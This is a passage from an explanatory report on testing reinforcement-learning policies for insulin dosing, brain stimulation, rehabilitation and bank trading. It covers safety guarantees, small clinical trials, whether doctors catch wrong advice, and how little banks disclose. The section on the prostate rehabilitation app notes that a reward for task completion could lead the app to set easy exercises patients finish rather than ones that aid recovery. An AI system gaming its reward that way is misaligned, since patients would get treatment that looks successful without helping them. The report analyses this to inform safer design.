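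A guarantee also holds only for patient populations like the one that produced the data. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have kidney failure and a 4% risk of severe hypoglycaemia under the new policy, while nobody else is at risk. The overall rate is 0.08%, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the hospital then opens a kidney unit and the share of patients with kidney failure rises to 20%, the same policy produces a rate of 0.8%, eight times the limit.

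Repeated testing is easier to correct for. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) divides the permitted chance of error by the number of policies tested on the same records. This requires surprisingly little extra data. With 1,000 policies, the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of ten, so a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 9,900 cases instead of 3,000.

As with the deflated Sharpe ratio, the number of attempts matters, and a result of "no solution found" may tempt a team to try again. If a team tests 20 harmful policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The same arithmetic applies to a policy that improves in steps, as in the driving method. If each of ten updates has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 40%.

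### What a refusal costs

Given these demands, a careful algorithm will often return no solution. This is arguably useful, because patients keep the care they would have had anyway and the hospital learns that its records don't hold enough evidence to support the change. Caution also helped in the SPIBB experiments when the current policy was already very good, because every other method sometimes made it noticeably worse.

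When the current policy was poor, however, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small datasets and was also safe, because almost any change was an improvement. Whether refusing to change is prudent therefore depends on how good current practice is, which the people relying on it may not know. Before the NICE-SUGAR trial, for example, an algorithm that required strong evidence for any change would have helped keep tight glucose control in place.

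Even a test that works as designed can do a lot of harm by rejecting a good policy. Suppose 25% of patients die under current care and a new policy would reduce that to 22%. If the hospital's records, after reweighting, carry as much information as 100 patients, a test at 95% confidence will reject the better policy about four times in five. In a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year, about 30 more would die each year than under the new policy. Lowering the required confidence would let through more good policies, but also more harmful ones.

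More records of the same kind may not help, for the reasons above, but a randomised trial would. It would need about 6,300 patients, slightly more than NICE-SUGAR enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 22%.

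## What happened when learned policies met real patients and markets?

Very few learned policies have been tested on real patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline studies published from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five tested their policies only on past data, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial, in which real patients received treatment that the policy had recommended or chosen. The 45 include the studies of GLUCOSE, the AI Clinician and the OVISS vasopressin policy. The three trials covered 36 patients, none in intensive care.

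| | Insulin for type 2 diabetes | Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | Rehabilitation after prostate surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Length | Up to 5 days | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes | 3 months |
| Comparison | None | Usual stimulation in the same patients | None |
| Limit on actions | 1 to 40 units per dose | No stronger than the clinician's setting | Preset ranges for each change |
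| Human check | A doctor confirmed the doses | Clinical experts supervised every session | A clinician reviewed uncertain cases |

### Insulin on a diabetes ward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describe RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients. They trained it on the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes. One neural network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to a dose, and a second learned to choose doses by practising on the first. Training minimised a sum of three terms:

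L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃

The first term favours doses that led to good glucose readings in the records, and the second favours doses that did so in the simulation. The third is a penalty that grows with the gap between the system's dose and the clinician's. It pulls the policy towards ordinary practice, but the other terms can outweigh it.

The only firm limit in the published method is the range of 1 to 40 units per dose. In another insulin trial that included the same Shanghai hospital, the median patient received about 30 units in a whole day. A single 40-unit dose could be a serious overdose and still fall within the range, so the real safeguard was the doctor, who confirmed the recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them.

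The team tested the system in two stages before the trial. First, 15 doctors and the system each chose doses for 40 past patients, and a panel of specialists reviewed the doses without knowing who had chosen them and supplied the reference answers. The system was off by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years of experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. Doctors at the bedside then reviewed 40 of the system's plans.

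In the trial, average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) in the last. Time below 3.9 mmol/L barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to the system. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, ate standard meals and received insulin every day, so most would have improved anyway. Glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L with the system, the same fall the researchers had assumed would occur when clinicians adjusted the insulin. They had made that assumption to calculate how many patients they needed, using a starting level of 11 mmol/L and drawing partly on earlier patients at the hospital.

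The safety result is also weaker than it sounds. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 17% per patient. Wang and colleagues fairly describe the trial as a proof of concept and call for larger ones.

### A brain stimulator that could only turn itself down

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to reduce the tremor and slowness of Parkinson's disease. Conventional devices deliver pulses at a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as slurred speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained policies to adjust the strength every two seconds.

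The state was the last 20 seconds of beta amplitude, the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to rise with the disease. The action was a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the strength that a clinician had already chosen for that patient. At each step, the reward was

−1 (if beta amplitude is at or above a threshold) − 0.3 × fraction

Over a single step, full stimulation is better than none only if it lowers the chance of crossing the threshold by more than 30 percentage points. The designers chose that figure to reflect how much symptom control they would trade for battery life.

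The upper limit is the simplest kind of hard constraint, and even a badly trained policy couldn't exceed it. It works well here because the clinician's setting is known to be tolerable for that patient. The limit also made real exploration possible. To collect training data, the team used a controller that picked strengths at random between a lower limit, chosen for the patient's safety and comfort, and the clinician's setting. Few other treatments could be varied at random like this on a patient who is awake and can ask to stop.

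The learned policy's range went down to zero, so it did not prevent too little stimulation. The team usually kept sessions without stimulation to five minutes to limit discomfort. Too little stimulation is much easier to recover from than an insulin overdose, because the symptoms are visible and staff can turn the stimulator back up.

Patients came in about once a month. Between visits, the researchers retrained the policies on each patient's data, ranked the candidates using a learned model of that patient, and chose two to four to test at the next visit. Patients received sessions of the usual fixed stimulation between tests. Some of the policies were compressed to leave time for the system's other tasks in each two-second cycle.

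The learned policies used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy, a statistically significant reduction in all four patients. Most comparisons with fixed stimulation showed no significant difference in tremor, hand movement, the patients' own ratings or beta amplitude. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the treatment worked equally well, but the study may also have been too small to detect a difference, since the learned policies ran for only about 15 hours in total. To show that a treatment is no worse, researchers need to set a non-inferiority margin in advance and rule out a loss larger than that.

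### Rewarding the exercise instead of the recovery

Many men leak urine after surgery for prostate cancer, and pelvic floor exercises help. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that adjusts each man's exercises, drinking schedule and toilet intervals. An action might add 15 minutes of exercise, and preset ranges prevent large changes.

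Unusually, the app's reward excluded clinical outcomes for safety reasons. Leakage responds slowly and differently in each patient, so a system rewarded for short-term improvements might push someone too hard. The app instead earned reward when patients completed their tasks and kept using it, and lost reward for abrupt changes or approaching a safety threshold.

This removes one danger but introduces a milder one. If patients complete a 10-minute programme 95% of the time and a 25-minute programme 70% of the time, a reward for completion favours the shorter one, even if the longer one leads to better recovery. The app could then learn to set exercises that people finish, whether or not those exercises improve continence. That may be an acceptable trade-off for pelvic floor training. A reward for following the treatment plan would make no sense for a sedated patient in intensive care, who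 can't do anything else.

The paper is inconsistent about both the reward and exploration. It says that the reward excludes clinical outcomes, but gives an example in which the penalties shrink when leakage falls. It also says that the system learns without exploring in patients, but then describes it occasionally trying an option that doesn't have the highest estimate, which is exploration. A trial report should state clearly whether the software experimented on its users.

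Median leakage fell from seven episodes a day to four. Again there was no control group, and this condition usually improves by itself over 3 to 12 months. Eleven of the 16 men had had surgery only one to three months earlier. Fan and colleagues say the results can't show that the app caused the improvement.

### The randomised trial

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest trial of software that recommends insulin doses to hospital doctors. The trial tested a system called iNCDSS on 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. For five days, half received doses recommended by the system and half received doses chosen by senior specialists with more than ten years of experience.

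| | iNCDSS | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70 to 180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at 54 to 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Median insulin per day | 27.2 units | 30.2 units |
| Patients with glucose below 40 mg/dL | 0 | 0 |

Ying and colleagues decided beforehand that the system would pass if they could rule out a loss of more than six percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in the system's favour (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the system passed comfortably. The lower insulin dose mostly reflected differences between the groups before the trial.

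On the published description, the trial shows that software can recommend insulin about as well as specialists do for these patients, but not that a system trained by reinforcement learning can. The article never uses the term "reinforcement learning". It describes the method as machine learning and refers to an earlier paper on iNCDSS for the details, not to the RL-DITR paper, although several of the same researchers worked on RL-DITR at the same hospital in the same period.

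Doctors had the final say here too. They chose the type of insulin treatment and reviewed the next day's doses on their morning rounds. The article gives no maximum dose, so it is unclear whether the software had one.

The trial also reduced risk by excluding people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, serious infections, or surgery during their stay. That was sensible for a first comparison, but these patients are the most likely to respond unexpectedly to insulin. The absence of severe hypoglycaemia in 75 patients also does not rule out a risk of about 4%.

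### Pumps that already dose without asking

Hundreds of thousands of people with type 1 diabetes were already wearing pumps that adjust insulin automatically when learned dosing systems were reaching their first dozens of patients. Most of these pumps are *hybrid* closed loops, in which the patient still enters meals and the software controls the rest of the dosing.

Insulin pump software mostly comes from control engineering. Medtronic's pumps use a PID controller, which tracks how far glucose is from its target. Other systems, such as Insulet's Omnipod 5, use *model predictive control*, which predicts the patient's glucose under different sequences of doses using a set of equations. The software picks the best sequence, delivers only the first dose, and recalculates when the next sensor reading arrives about five minutes later. Some pumps adapt a few settings to the user over time, but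 none has to try unfamiliar doses to learn their effects.

Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, has firm limits. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and stops the background insulin if the prediction falls below 70 mg/dL. If the prediction is above 180 mg/dL, it can give an extra dose of 60% of the calculated correction, up to six units, at most once an hour. After 20 minutes without sensor readings, the pump returns to the background rate that the patient and doctor programmed.

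The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, even though an overdose from an automated insulin pump could kill someone. It did so because the developers could collect the evidence it needed. Glucose is easy to measure, and doctors broadly agree on what a good reading is. The effect of a dose shows within hours, and the UVA/Padova simulator let developers find many faults early. The fallback was the patient's previous treatment, so it was already familiar.

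The comparison with treatment without an automated pump also matters, because people with type 1 diabetes still have to take insulin and make mistakes, particularly overnight. In the main six-month trial of Control-IQ, 112 people used the system and 56 used a sensor and pump without it. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and remained at 59% without it. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but one person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. The trial gathered about 20,000 days of use, compared with at most 80 days for RL-DITR.

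Developers are starting to use neural networks in insulin pumps, but cautiously. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including one by Pryor and colleagues of a system called AIDANET. Its developers replaced a model predictive controller with a very small neural network. In a comparison on past data, 99% of the network's doses were within about 0.03 units of the original controller's, and the doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

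Six adults then used AIDANET for a week without having to announce meals. Their glucose was in range about 68% of the time and below range 1.6% of the time. A trial of six people can't establish much about safety, but comparing the network with the original controller helps a great deal because it shows how far the network departs from a method engineers already understand.

The developer of a policy trained by reinforcement learning can't reuse an existing controller's safety evidence in this way. If the policy gave the same doses as the controller, there would be little reason to use it. Where its doses differ, the old evidence no longer applies, and the developer needs new evidence for those doses.

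Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted insulin systems appear safe and can match conventional care. However, they define AI broadly, including chatbots, adaptive dose calculators and systems that react to exercise. Their conclusion is therefore encouraging for insulin software in general but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Would a doctor catch a dangerous dose?

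The hospital trials of RL-DITR and iNCDSS both relied on doctors to reject bad advice. The trials show that doctors usually accept the advice, but not that doctors would notice a mistake.

In the iNCDSS trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%) and turned down eight. If one recommendation in 100 had been dangerous, there would have been seven or eight dangerous ones, and the eight that doctors turned down could have included all of them or none. Ying and colleagues recorded these decisions but didn't explain them in the article.

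In RL-DITR's bedside test, doctors at first judged about 70% of the 40 plans acceptable. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, after working with the system every day, they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. If the plans were the same both times, as the description suggests, only the doctors' judgment had changed. They may have learned that the system's advice was better than it looked, or they may have started to check it less carefully. In the trial that followed, doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations.

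The direct way to test how doctors respond to wrong advice is to give it to them deliberately, in a setting where no patient can be hurt. Researchers have done this for other medical decisions. In 2021, Maia Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, with and without software recommendations. The clinicians made significantly worse choices when they received wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation than when they decided alone.

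Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the software's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly. There is no obvious reason why a tired doctor would be better at spotting a wrong insulin dose, although choosing a dose is a different task from reading an image.

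A training method that keeps the policy close to clinicians' habits may make its mistakes harder to spot. If a patient normally takes six units of insulin, anyone would notice a dose of thirty, but a dose of eight looks routine and could still be too much if the patient has stopped eating. A doctor who only checks whether the dose looks normal is repeating a test that the training already applied. The check adds protection when the doctor uses information the software lacks, such as the fact that the patient hasn't touched lunch.

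Human review also covers only the decisions that are sent to a person. Fan and colleagues' app requests clinician review when the model's uncertainty is high or the case is complicated, so a mistake made with low uncertainty in an apparently simple case would not trigger a review. Nobody could approve a brain stimulator's settings every two seconds, so the staff in that study watched the patient instead. This works for tremor but would not reveal a harm that takes a week to appear.

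One proposal is to give the doctor several acceptable treatments rather than a single recommendation. Tang, Modi, Sjoding and Wiens published a version for sepsis in 2020. The idea is to keep every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best. Suppose the estimates for four doses are:

| Dose | Estimated value | Offered if within 10% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.47 | Yes |
| Medium | 0.50 | Yes |
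| High | 0.48 | Yes |
| Very high | 0.20 | No |

The software offers the first three, and the doctor picks one using information that isn't in the record. Having to choose may encourage more thought than a button marked "adopt". It is also more honest, since the data rarely justify a preference between 0.48 and 0.50.

Small losses can add up, though. If the doctor's choice gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 decisions, only about 40% would be left at the end, so the estimates have to account for the weaker options doctors might pick later. The list also depends on those estimates being accurate, and a confounded record could put a harmful dose on it that would appear to be a recommended option. Frost and colleagues count this study among the 45 that used only past data, so it can't show whether doctors choose better from a list.

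Better tests of oversight would not be expensive. A hospital could mix a few dangerous recommendations into a simulated ward round and count how many its doctors reject. It would also need to count the good recommendations they reject, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every dangerous one. Repeating the test after three months of use would show whether doctors become less attentive.

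### What banks have disclosed

Banks have used learned trading policies longer than hospitals have used learned dosing policies, and on a much larger scale, but have published far less about the results. Most public information comes from the banks themselves or from interviews with their staff.

JPMorgan told the *Financial Times* in 2017 that it was using a system called LOXM to execute client orders in European shares. The bank said that LOXM had learned from a very large number of past and simulated trades and had outperformed existing methods in a pilot. In 2020, Royal Bank of Canada's investment banking arm launched Aiden, an execution service for clients, and said that it used deep reinforcement learning to adapt to changing markets. Both banks wanted clients to send them more orders, so they had a reason to describe their systems favorably.

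The best-known work on hedging also involves JPMorgan, whose researchers helped develop *deep hedging*. In this method, a neural network is trained on simulated price paths to choose trades that reduce a measure of risk, such as CVaR, after trading costs. The trade publication Risk.net reported in 2019 that the bank was using the method for part of its index options business. The research papers explain the mathematics and include results from simulated markets, but not from the live system.

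These reports make it reasonable to believe that learned policies have handled real orders for years without a publicly known disaster on the scale of Knight Capital's. That is weak evidence of safety, because a bank can lose several million dollars on a faulty algorithm without outsiders hearing of it, and outsiders can't tell how much of the trading the learned part controls. If a policy only chooses between two prices for a small order, inside tight limits, we could watch it run for a decade and learn nothing about how it would behave with more freedom.

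To judge these systems, an outsider would need to know how many orders they handle and how their worst 1% of results compare with those of the older algorithm. It would help even more to know how often the pre-trade checks block an order and how often a trader takes over. A policy that reaches its limits once a year is very different from one that reaches them every morning, even if the final trading costs are the same. The banks should already have most of these figures, because the rules on automated trading require them to monitor their systems and keep records. But the rules don't require them to publish the figures.

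Banks have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a competitor who knew how an execution policy behaved could trade against it. They could still publish yearly counts of blocked orders and manual interventions without revealing the strategy. Failed projects are also harder to detect in finance than in medicine. Wang and colleagues entered their diabetes trial in a public register, so an outsider can see that it took place and ask what happened. A bank that tries a learned hedging policy for six months and then switches it off has no such register and no commercial reason to disclose the attempt.
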